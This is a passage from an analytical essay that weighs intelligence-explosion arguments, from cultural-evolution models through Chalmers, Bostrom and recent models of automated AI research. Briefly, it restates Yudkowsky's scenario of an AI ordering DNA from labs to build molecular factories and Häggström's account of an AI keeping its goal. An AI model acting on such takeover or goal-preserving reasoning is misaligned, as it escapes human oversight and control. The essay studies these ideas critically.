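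*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) found the opposite in an experiment with paper planes. Participants saw planes made by one, two or four predecessors. Of these three groups, only those who saw one predecessor's work improved their flight distance over the generations, and they improved about as much as people working alone. The larger groups produced more variety and some better planes, but participants did not take advantage of them. An exploratory analysis suggested that seeing several designs at once overloaded their working memory. If so, the limits of individual minds can stop a society from benefiting from its size.

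### Objections to the population explanation

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the population explanation partly because they dispute its assumption that learners copy the most skilled person. In simulations, population size has no effect if people copy only a parent or the most common behaviour. If they copy at random, it affects skill only within a certain range of sizes. Many studies of small societies report that children learn mostly from their parents.

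In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people usually learn first from their parents and later from anyone noticeably better. The Aka of central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, but boys also learn to hunt from great elephant hunters. Henrich had already allowed for this mixture in 2004. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, skill changes p times as fast, but the group size needed to avoid losses stays the same. If everyone copied only their parents, average skill would never change, so the growth of technology would also be unexplained.

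The reply is convincing on this point. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) himself had concluded that Henrich's model "largely withstands" tests with other assumptions, although a related model of the earlier rise of complex culture in the Stone Age did not withstand them.

The critics have a stronger case on Tasmania. According to Vaesen and colleagues, the only artifacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making are bone points, which were easy to make by breaking a bone and rubbing it on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy canoes, which were harder to make. Henrich thought the skill of making warm clothing might have been lost along with bone tools, so the loss may have been larger than the points alone suggest. But his list of missing technologies included some that Tasmanians may never have had. Henrich and colleagues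 left the discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and argued that little depends on one example.

The two sides also count the evidence differently. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population against at least one other explanation, and only two supported population. They add that neither of those two accounted for specialisation. Large societies have more full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who get better through practice, so a link between population and technology may not come from copying. Henrich and colleagues object that three of the six negative studies use the same or similar data, that another contains no real test, and that the count leaves out supportive research on languages and cities.

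Their more fundamental objection is that a census doesn't measure how many people share information, which is the number that matters in the theory. A small band that trades with its neighbours may belong to a very large group of learners. Kline and Boyd chose islands partly for this reason. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to refute with ordinary population figures, because a researcher who finds no correlation can always suspect unmeasured contact.

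The anthropologist Dwight Read rejects this whole approach. His *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) finds that the data from Tasmania and Oceania do not support Henrich's model. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) adds that the model works only if some people have implausibly high skill, and that the hunter-gatherer data all favour environmental risk as the explanation. The answer may also depend on how complexity is defined. Henrich defines it by how hard a skill is to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) instead used Herbert Simon's definition, based on how far the parts of a thing depend on one another, and found that population mattered much less.

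Population size probably affects technology in some circumstances, especially in farming societies and for skills that are hard to copy, but it is not a general explanation of toolkits. This uncertainty does little to support the view that rising intelligence drove technology, because none of the critics' alternatives (environmental risk, mobility, population pressure and specialisation) requires one group of people to be innately more intelligent than another.

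### Kremer's model

Michael Kremer's 1993 model, in which technology grows faster as population rises, applies the population explanation to all of human history. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the result, so ten times as many people produce ten times as many inventions. The benefit is much smaller in Henrich's model, where going from 1,000 learners to 10,000 raises the change in skill per generation by only 2.3b. The models differ because Kremer's describes how a large group contains more inventors, and Henrich's describes how it is less likely to forget what they invented. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* (2023) also separates these two processes.

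Causation also runs from technology to population, since better farming feeds more people. To address this, Kremer compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. The larger regions would have started with more people, for reasons unrelated to their later inventions. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, had died out.

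The ranking fits the model, but five regions is a very small sample. Eurasia also had more large animals suitable for farming than the other regions, which would have helped its inhabitants regardless of population size. Henrich also used Tasmania, so it can't count as separate evidence for both models. Kremer does show that a model can reproduce the broad acceleration of human history without any growth in individual ability.

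### Chimpanzees and inventors

Individual ability looks more important when we compare species. Chimpanzees live in groups, use tools and learn from each other. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group that developed a new technique by combining several animals' explorations, then spread it by observation. Yet no chimpanzee society has developed anything like human technology. Yudkowsky uses the comparison to argue that improvements in brains can have enormous returns, since humans, whose brains are a few times larger and have better mental algorithms, are the only species to have visited the Moon.

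Defenders of the collective brain answer that people's main advantage is in learning from others, not in solving problems alone. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and causes, but the children did much better on social learning. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, are sympathetic to Henrich's broader view, which they summarise as the claim that cumulative culture, not individual "smartness", lets people dominate so many habitats.

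Previous experience matters for chimpanzees too. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe an experiment in which researchers put honey in holes drilled in logs. Chimpanzees from communities that already used dipping sticks made sticks to get the honey out. Other chimpanzees failed, and ignored or threw away a stick that the researchers had left in the hole.

But accurate copying is itself a cognitive ability. If better social learning made cumulative culture possible, then a change in individual minds started the process. The defenders' own models allow for this. In the simulation behind *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, large brains and heavy reliance on social learning evolve together only when copying is very accurate. The threshold is about 85 percent even when most animals already learn from others. Muthukrishna and Henrich also list "smart ancestors" among the conditions for the human take-off,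 because someone has to discover things worth copying. A modest improvement in ability could therefore have had a huge effect by carrying a species over a threshold. A further improvement might not have the same effect, because people have already crossed that threshold.

Differences between living people provide a second kind of evidence. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a correlation of only 0.20 between IQ and creativity, or 4 percent of the variation. But invention is rarer than a good score on a creativity test, and ability seems to matter more for it. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit, Ari Hyytinen and Otto Toivanen, 2017) linked Finnish men's test scores from military service with records of patents and family income. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, and the effect was larger than for becoming a doctor or lawyer. It remained in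 comparisons of brothers close in age, which remove much of the influence of family background.

Part of the effect came through education, and parents' income still mattered after the researchers controlled for IQ. This fits the idea of a collective brain, in which talented people need access to knowledge before they can add to it. The Finnish data are good evidence that ability affects who invents, but weaker evidence about how many more inventions a more intelligent population would produce. If several people are close to the same invention, the most able may just patent it first, and society gains only the time the runner-up would have needed to finish. But if everyone were more able, the first inventor would probably finish sooner too.

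### Constant factors

A factor that stayed constant can't explain change over time, but raising it might still have a large effect. Suppose a field gets the same rainfall every year, and its yield doubles as the farmer adds fertiliser. Rain explains none of the increase, but more rain might double the yield again, make no difference, or flood the field. The farmer can't tell which from past records, because no year had more rain.

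Native intelligence has stayed roughly constant for the last 20,000 years, so models can explain technological growth without it. In those same models, however, a change in intelligence could have a large effect. Doubling δ, the term in the idea production function that includes individual ability, would double the flow of new ideas. If λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, is 0.5, a society would need four times as many researchers to get the same increase.

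Henrich's model gives a similar result. A group of 1,000 gradually loses the hard skill in the table, for which a is 8. If its members learned a little more accurately, so that a fell to 7, they would improve the skill by 0.48 per generation. With a still at 8, the group would need about 2,700 members to improve the skill as quickly. The model assumes that everyone has the same cognitive abilities, which is appropriate for comparing human societies but means that it can't predict how much greater intelligence would reduce a. Neither equation guarantees that greater intelligence would speed up progress. If researchers are waiting for a telescope or a clinical trial, doubling their ability may not double δ.

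In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of an essay by Lukas Gloor, Vinding imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy, because the equipment would be the same. He accepts that people might improve the equipment more quickly, but expects physical limits to constrain those improvements. Many engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 percent of their maximum possible efficiency, so even perfect designs would make them only about 2.5 to 7 times as efficient.

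The first part of this argument is right about the period immediately after the change, but it barely covers the following decades, when people could use their new ability to develop new tools. The limits on efficiency are real, but they apply to particular kinds of machine. In 1800 horses were already about as fast as they could be, but people travelled faster in the following century because engineers built railways.

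## Does the intelligence explosion argument need general intelligence?

Good's argument assumes that a more intelligent machine would also be better at designing machines. We can hardly test this against human history, because people's native intelligence has changed so little. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) made Good's assumption precise, then tried to restate the argument without mentioning intelligence.

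### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers distinguishes machines more intelligent than any person from superintelligent machines, which are at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. To get from the first to the second, he relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

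Suppose the best human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence, and the best machine they can design scores 110, or 10 percent higher. If the thesis is true, the best machine that this first machine can design is at least 10 percent more intelligent than the first, so it scores at least 121. Chalmers contrasts this with diminishing returns, where a gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on.

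| | Designers | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate returns | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133.1 | None |
| Diminishing returns | 100 | 110 | 115.5 | 118.4 | About 121.4 |

With proportionate returns, the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as people after 49 generations. With diminishing returns, their intelligence never reaches 122, even though each machine is more intelligent than its designer, as Good's argument requires.

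The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered him in 2012 in a second paper called *The Singularity*, which replied to 26 commentaries. He pointed out that his argument stipulates a minimum gain in each generation. The stipulation makes the argument valid, but someone still has to show that real machines would satisfy it. Chalmers agreed that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. The thesis only has to be true of one type of machine for enough generations.

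A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, existing teachers train a superteacher who surpasses them all. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain would eventually reduce the gains. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so a defender of Good needs a reason to think designing machines has better returns than teaching.

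### Other capacities in place of intelligence

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, or that one scale could cover both people and machines. Chalmers therefore offers a version of the argument that uses two cognitive capacities, G and H, and makes three assumptions:

1. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
2. An increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
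3. A large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H, a capacity that people care about.

It follows that G and H will both rise far above human levels, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevents it. G could be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning. In the original argument, intelligence is both G and H.

The link between G and H can be much weaker than the link between G and the ability to create more of it. Chalmers imagines that a hundredfold increase in H might take a thousandfold increase in G. At 10 percent growth in G per generation, this would take 73 generations, compared with 49 if H grew in proportion to G. The systems with G need not even have H, as long as they can create other systems that do. For instance, better designers may be better at designing happy systems without being happier themselves.

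Hutter mostly agrees with this analysis but notes that, because it avoids defining intelligence, it does not describe what a society of ultraintelligent beings would be like. This is a fair criticism of the analysis as a description of the future, but it does not affect the argument's logic, because whether the assumptions hold for programming ability does not depend on whether programming ability counts as intelligence.

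G could also be the research ability of a whole group. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics that Tom Davidson of Forethought Research co-wrote, describes the singularity hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. This definition doesn't require the machines to keep getting more intelligent. In an online discussion of the paper, Davidson's co-author imagined copying a talented engineer called Ava. Every copy would be as good as Ava, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring people has to accept less and less able ones. A critic accepted that a few copies might raise output in proportion, but expected a company staffed only by Avas to share all her blind spots. Both points are plausible, and together they suggest that copying would work well at first and less well later, unless the copies learned different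 things.

### Turing and the average person

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design capacities was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. A 10 percent gain in ability might therefore lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10 percent.

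Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the example conflates intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so his success does not show that design capacity rises with intelligence. Chalmers could instead use design capacity as G, but then the example would need Turing's machines to be good designers, and it is not obvious that they could design anything. Nor is it obvious that the gap in design capacity between Turing and other people was small, since his designs are evidence that it was large.

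Thorstad also points out that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. These objections are convincing. The example also leaves out the technology available to Turing. A person with the same brain in 1700 would have had no electronic valves, telephone engineers or modern mathematical logic. Turing's design capacity depended on techne as well as intelligence, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

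### Intelligence and computer hardware

Some forecasts avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by using computing power instead. Thorstad argues that this greatly exaggerates progress. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent in 50 years. He asks anyone who believes this to explain what "intelligence" means and why such a large increase did not have larger effects.

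He also cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The result depends partly on the scales used to measure performance. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, for example, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

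Thorstad invited his opponents to find a measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, and wrote that "no plausible metrics have been provided". One has been available since 2025, when the research organisation METR began publishing the time horizon of AI systems. This is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It has grown exponentially, so Thorstad's claim that performance has improved at best linearly on almost any metric is also out of date.

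He asked for an explanation of how such a metric relates to design ability, and that explanation is still needed. A system that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at designing its successor. Developers also used exponentially more computing power as time horizons grew, so the trend does not show what a system would achieve by improving itself with a fixed supply of chips.

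### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses a formula that makes the missing unit easier to see:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Bostrom illustrates the formula with an AI that has just begun to contribute as much to its own improvement as its outside developers do. The developers' effort stays constant, and would double the AI's intelligence every 18 months without its help. The AI's own effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. Recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so each doubling of intelligence makes the next unit half as hard to gain. If I starts at 1, then

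dI/dt = c(1 + I)I

where c is about 0.0385 per month. In the brackets, 1 is the developers' effort and I is the AI's. The last I comes from the falling recalcitrance. Intelligence doubles after 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18.

The dramatic growth comes mostly from the assumption about recalcitrance. The following table compares that assumption with two alternatives, using the same starting speed in every row.

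| Recalcitrance | Months until intelligence doubles | Intelligence after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 7.5 | Infinite |
| Stays constant | 10.5 | 3 times the starting level |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 | 2.1 times the starting level |

The formula needs consistent units. If a modeller counts optimisation power in researchers, recalcitrance has to be in researcher-months per unit of intelligence, and the result is in units of intelligence per month. Researchers and months are easy to count, but intelligence has no agreed unit.

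Bostrom takes the unit for I from computing. He assumes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, which he says roughly matches Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) combined with advances in software. If I is computing capacity, people can measure it, but they need evidence that an AI's design effort rises in proportion to it. If I is design ability, design effort is proportional to it by definition, but there is no record of design ability doubling every 18 months. Bostrom needs one quantity for which both the doubling and the proportionality hold.

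Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant. The research needed for each doubling of hardware capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so he concludes that recalcitrance rose. But recalcitrance is the effort per unit, not per doubling. At one doubling every two years, transistors per chip rose about 3-million-fold over the period, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of roughly 160,000. If transistors were the right measure of intelligence, and an AI's design effort rose in proportion to them, Bostrom's curve would still become infinite. Thorstad's better objection is that intelligence does not rise in proportion to hardware.

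### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Yudkowsky thinks people can estimate the returns on cognitive reinvestment without first agreeing on a scale of intelligence. The physicist Enrico Fermi calculated exactly when the first nuclear pile would sustain a chain reaction, but nobody understands cognitive algorithms well enough to do the same for self-improvement. Yudkowsky hopes to answer the coarser question of whether the returns are high enough for self-improvement to sustain itself.

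He considers the time evolution took as one piece of evidence. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If improvements in brains had become exponentially harder to find, the later step should have taken much longer. The comparison uses years and observable achievements, so it doesn't require an estimate of the IQ of *Homo erectus*.

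It does, however, require the two steps to be similar in size. If the later step was much smaller, equal times would be compatible with steeply diminishing returns. Yudkowsky calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also does not by itself establish the proportionality thesis. Because natural selection improved these brains, the fossil record may show how hard better minds are to find, but not how much greater intelligence helps in finding them.

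Yudkowsky's nuclear example is more useful for understanding the speed of the process. In the first pile, about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were "delayed", meaning they came from the later decay of fission products. The pile needed these neutrons to sustain its reaction, so its output grew slowly. With the same multiplication factor from immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

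An AI that rewrites its own software, or buys time on existing computers, would improve much faster than an equally intelligent AI that had to wait for new chip factories. In Yudkowsky's scenario for a rapid explosion, the AI first makes these quick improvements and then emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which return the products within 72 hours. It uses the products to build molecular factories and, eventually, faster processors. Yudkowsky wants to track intelligence, but the scenario works only if other people's laboratories already exist and accept the AI's orders.

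### Müller and Cannon's two notions of intelligence

A related dispute concerns the argument that superintelligent AI is an existential risk. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each.

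Müller and Cannon argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has general intelligence like a person's, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis, by contrast, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. A program that plays superhuman chess has high instrumental intelligence, but it is harmless because its model covers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account its electricity supply and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can reason so broadly would not also evaluate whether winning at chess is worthwhile.

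In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that an AI could ask whether to change its goal, but would have to judge the answer by the goal it already has. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might consider preserving ecosystems instead. It would work out which goal leads to more paperclips, and would usually keep the old one. It might switch if a more powerful AI promised to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips in return, but its reason would still be to get more paperclips. All of this reasoning is instrumental, although it extends far beyond any one task.

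Häggström concedes that his answer fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. He doubts this, but admits that his reasoning is slightly circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Müller and Cannon can point out that people revise their goals after reflection. Even so, Häggström has shown that both premises can use the same notion of intelligence, so the ambiguity of the word "intelligence" does not by itself make the argument invalid.

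This objection is weaker against Good's argument, because designing a better machine requires only instrumental ability. Techne would also fit both premises of the risk argument, since people can use tools for almost any goal, and a machine with access to laboratories and power stations would be harder to control than an equally intelligent one without them.

### Can techne be the capacity that grows?

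The general version of Chalmers's argument requires a cognitive capacity, and techne is only partly cognitive. But he comes close to including techne when he discusses "extended minds", people whose thinking relies on sophisticated technology around them. If their abilities are great enough, he counts them as greater-than-human intelligence. So it is reasonable to replace G with techne and see which of his assumptions are still plausible.

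People can clearly create systems with more techne than they have themselves. Every large engineering firm is an example, and each generation has left better tools to the next. History supports this claim better for techne than for intelligence. The third assumption is also easier to defend for techne, because a large enough rise in techne would, almost by definition, let people or machines do many more of the things anyone cares about.

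The second assumption, that more techne brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create techne, is the difficult one. In some fields, research has become less productive despite better tools. Thorstad cites the number of new drugs approved by US regulators per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, which fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, although chemists had far better instruments by then. Stricter regulation probably explains part of the fall. In agriculture, rich countries raised their research spending by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent. AI systems might work faster or in greater numbers than the human researchers behind these figures, but they would face the same problem if the easy discoveries had already been made.

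Some critics think intelligence depends on a body and a culture. Chalmers replies that developers can give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate its whole environment. A simulation would supply language, customs and stored knowledge, but it would not produce real chips. His example of extreme speed has a similar weakness. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Most of the project's money went into plants for producing uranium and plutonium, so thinking faster would have shortened only part of the work.

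Changing the quantity therefore does not remove the argument for an explosion, but it changes what its defenders have to show:

| Capacity that grows | Link to creating more of it | Link to abilities people care about |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | Plausible, but with little direct evidence | Depends on access to tools |
| Programming ability | Direct for software | Has to extend to chips, medicine and industry |
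| Techne | Depends on factories, energy and experiments as well as ideas | Close to true by definition |

The loop is easy to believe if the argument is about programming ability, but a defender then has to show that better programs would lead to better factories and medicines. Techne already includes the factories and medicines, so the defender has to show instead that the whole collection of tools can improve itself at a proportionate rate. If the argument is about intelligence, Chalmers can set aside a shortage of chips as an exception, an unfavourable circumstance that stops a machine from using its full ability. But a machine without chips has less techne, so in that version the shortage counts directly against the proportionality thesis.

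## What quantity drives progress in current models of AI research?

Most current models of AI research track research labour and have no variable for general intelligence. Research labour grows when companies add chips or find ways to run more AI researchers on the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which AI systems expand the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Some newer models split research labour into parts, such as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Others add the chips, factories and customers that AI research depends on.

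### The efficiency loop

The simplest of these models adapt the idea production function, in which the flow of new ideas depends on the number of researchers, L, and the stock of ideas, A. They assume that AI systems can already do research as well as people, and redefine A as efficiency, the amount of research that AI systems do per unit of computing power. If C is the computing power that a company devotes to AI researchers, its research labour is

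L = C·A

Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and each chip runs five AI researchers, so L is 5,000. If they find an algorithm that halves the computing power each of them needs, L rises to 10,000 with the same chips. Substituting CA for L in the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A was 1−β. AI researchers add λ to it, because every gain in efficiency also enlarges the workforce. Growth is hyperbolic if the new exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate of efficiency rises by about 15 percent each time efficiency doubles. If the two values are swapped, the growth rate falls toward zero, dropping by about 13 percent at each doubling.

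Extra chips speed up the loop but do not determine whether it explodes, because C has no effect on the exponent of A. If λ is 0.7, ten times as many chips make efficiency grow about five times as fast at any given level of A.

In this model, the amount of labour explodes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests treating the result as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and the fastest path presumably combines more labour with greater intelligence. This is reasonable if AI systems can already do all of the research, as the model assumes. But if they cannot do some task, a million copies may all fail at it.

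### Returns to software research

Whether λ exceeds β is an empirical question. Eth and Davidson (2025) approach it in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by estimating the returns to software research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. These returns correspond to λ/β, so if they are above 1, the loop produces a software intelligence explosion, an acceleration of AI progress that sustains itself while hardware stays fixed.

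They illustrate the threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. Later doublings need more papers because the easy ideas have already been found. Each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last in one scenario and 1.5 times as many in the other.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed (threefold rise) | Months | Papers needed (1.5-fold rise) | Months |
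|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both scenarios. But in the second, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding them, so each doubling of efficiency takes a quarter less time than the one before, and the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. In the long run, the returns are about 0.6 in the first scenario and 1.7 in the second.

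For real returns, Eth and Davidson rely mostly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which compared improvements in algorithms with growth in research effort:

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
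| Algorithms in general (Eth and Davidson's own rough estimate) | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 2.4. They raise the estimate to a best guess of 1 to 4 because it leaves out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. But computing power grew throughout the period the data cover, and researchers may have needed that growth to discover better algorithms. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is fixed. The threshold lies inside this range, and both adjustments are judgments, so the historical record does not settle whether the loop would explode.

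A loop that gradually slows down could still be fast for a while. Suppose software takes a month to double when AI systems first take over all the research. If the returns are 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55 and 74 days, and software improves about 30-fold in just under a year. If the returns are 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a central estimate of 1.2 for the returns. They think there is about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

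### Can one number measure research labour?

Eth and Davidson measure improvements in AI systems' efficiency and capability on a single scale. They count a new system as one doubling of software if it raises AI's total cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar total, which combines the effects of smarter models, more efficient models and more computing power. It estimates that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour.

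These totals are based on the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace an excellent one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible. His example is that, under the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a weak AI system would be equivalent to a strong one.

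A large number of researchers can make up for limited ability when results are easy to check. If a thousand mediocre programmers each try a different way of speeding up a program, one of them may succeed, and timing each version will show which one. Choosing a research direction this way is much harder if each choice takes two years to produce results, because no laboratory can try a thousand directions and keep the best. The assumption that numbers can make up for ability therefore fits some parts of AI research better than others.

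Adding researchers may speed up progress less than the standard models assume, even if all the researchers are equally able. These models use λ to account for duplicated work but keep it constant however large the workforce becomes. With λ at 0.5, a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress a thousand times as fast. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, since extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. It still calls a technological explosion probable once AI does the research.

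Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, known for the idea production function) uses three features of a research field instead of a single number. Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. Tadepalli's model uses all three to work out when AI research would explode.

### Tadepalli's task model

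In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, but AI systems can do only some. The tasks are complements, so rapid progress on most of them cannot fully make up for slow progress on the rest. For example, a laboratory that writes code a thousand times faster can still be held back by the time it takes to decide which experiments to run.

Total research output, R, takes the place of the number of researchers in the idea production function. It depends on four quantities:

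- α is the automated task share, the fraction of research tasks that AI can do at all. Tadepalli calls this "capability".
- L is the number of human researchers, which stays fixed.
- X is the amount of AI labour, measured in equivalent human researchers. It is the product of efficiency and a fixed amount of computing power.
- σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. At 0, the scarcest task sets the pace of the whole project. The model requires σ to be below 1.

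If the laboratory assigns people and AI systems to tasks as productively as possible, then

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This applies when α is at most X/(L+X). Above that threshold, AI labour is spread so thinly that people also help with the automated tasks, and research output is L+X.

Suppose that AI can do half of the tasks, AI labour is ten times human labour, and σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. Setting L to 1 and X to 10 gives the following:

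1. X/(L+X) is 0.91, so the longer formula applies.
2. The term for AI is 0.5^1.639 × 10^(−0.639), or about 0.074.
3. The term for people is 0.5^1.639 × 1, or about 0.321.
4. Their sum is 0.395, and 0.395^(−1.564) is about 4.3.

Research output is therefore about 4.3 times what the people could produce alone. A model with a single number for research labour would add the 10 to the 1 and get 11. The next table shows how the result changes with more AI labour or a larger automated share.

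| AI labour compared with human labour | Research output with half of tasks automatable | Research output with 90 percent automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | about 370 |

If AI can automate half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research output above 5.9 times the human level. Output can exceed the human level because people can concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do, and because progress on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of labour on the rest. Automating a larger share of tasks raises the maximum output, but the laboratory then needs more AI labour to get near it. If AI labour is ten times human labour, output cannot exceed 11 times the human level, however many tasks AI can do.

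To close the loop, Tadepalli makes both properties of AI depend on the technology level. When A rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. A software intelligence explosion then requires two conditions:

- Efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
- Task-share returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The first condition is the old one, that λ exceeds β, if A measures efficiency directly so that η equals 1. It holds when AI labour more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The second holds when the ceiling on research output more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The factor 1−σ appears because the ceiling rises faster than the human-only share falls. With σ at 0.61, halving the human-only share makes the ceiling 5.9 times as high.

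If efficiency improves fast enough but the automated share of tasks does not grow fast enough, people eventually hold up the research because they still have to do the remaining tasks. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If the automated share grows fast enough but efficiency does not, AI systems can do more kinds of work, but there are too few of them because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

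In this model, the share of research that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so whether an explosion occurs depends on how quickly that share shrinks. Researchers can therefore apply the model to data from before full automation, the point at which Eth and Davidson begin their analysis.

### Estimates from recent AI progress

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. He combines four estimates of efficiency, giving half the weight to a study of the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. That study found a 3.2-fold gain per year after removing the effect of better hardware. The other three estimates concern the computing power needed for language models and image recognition. Together, the four estimates imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research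 staff grows about 2.4-fold, so the returns are 1.07, barely above the threshold.

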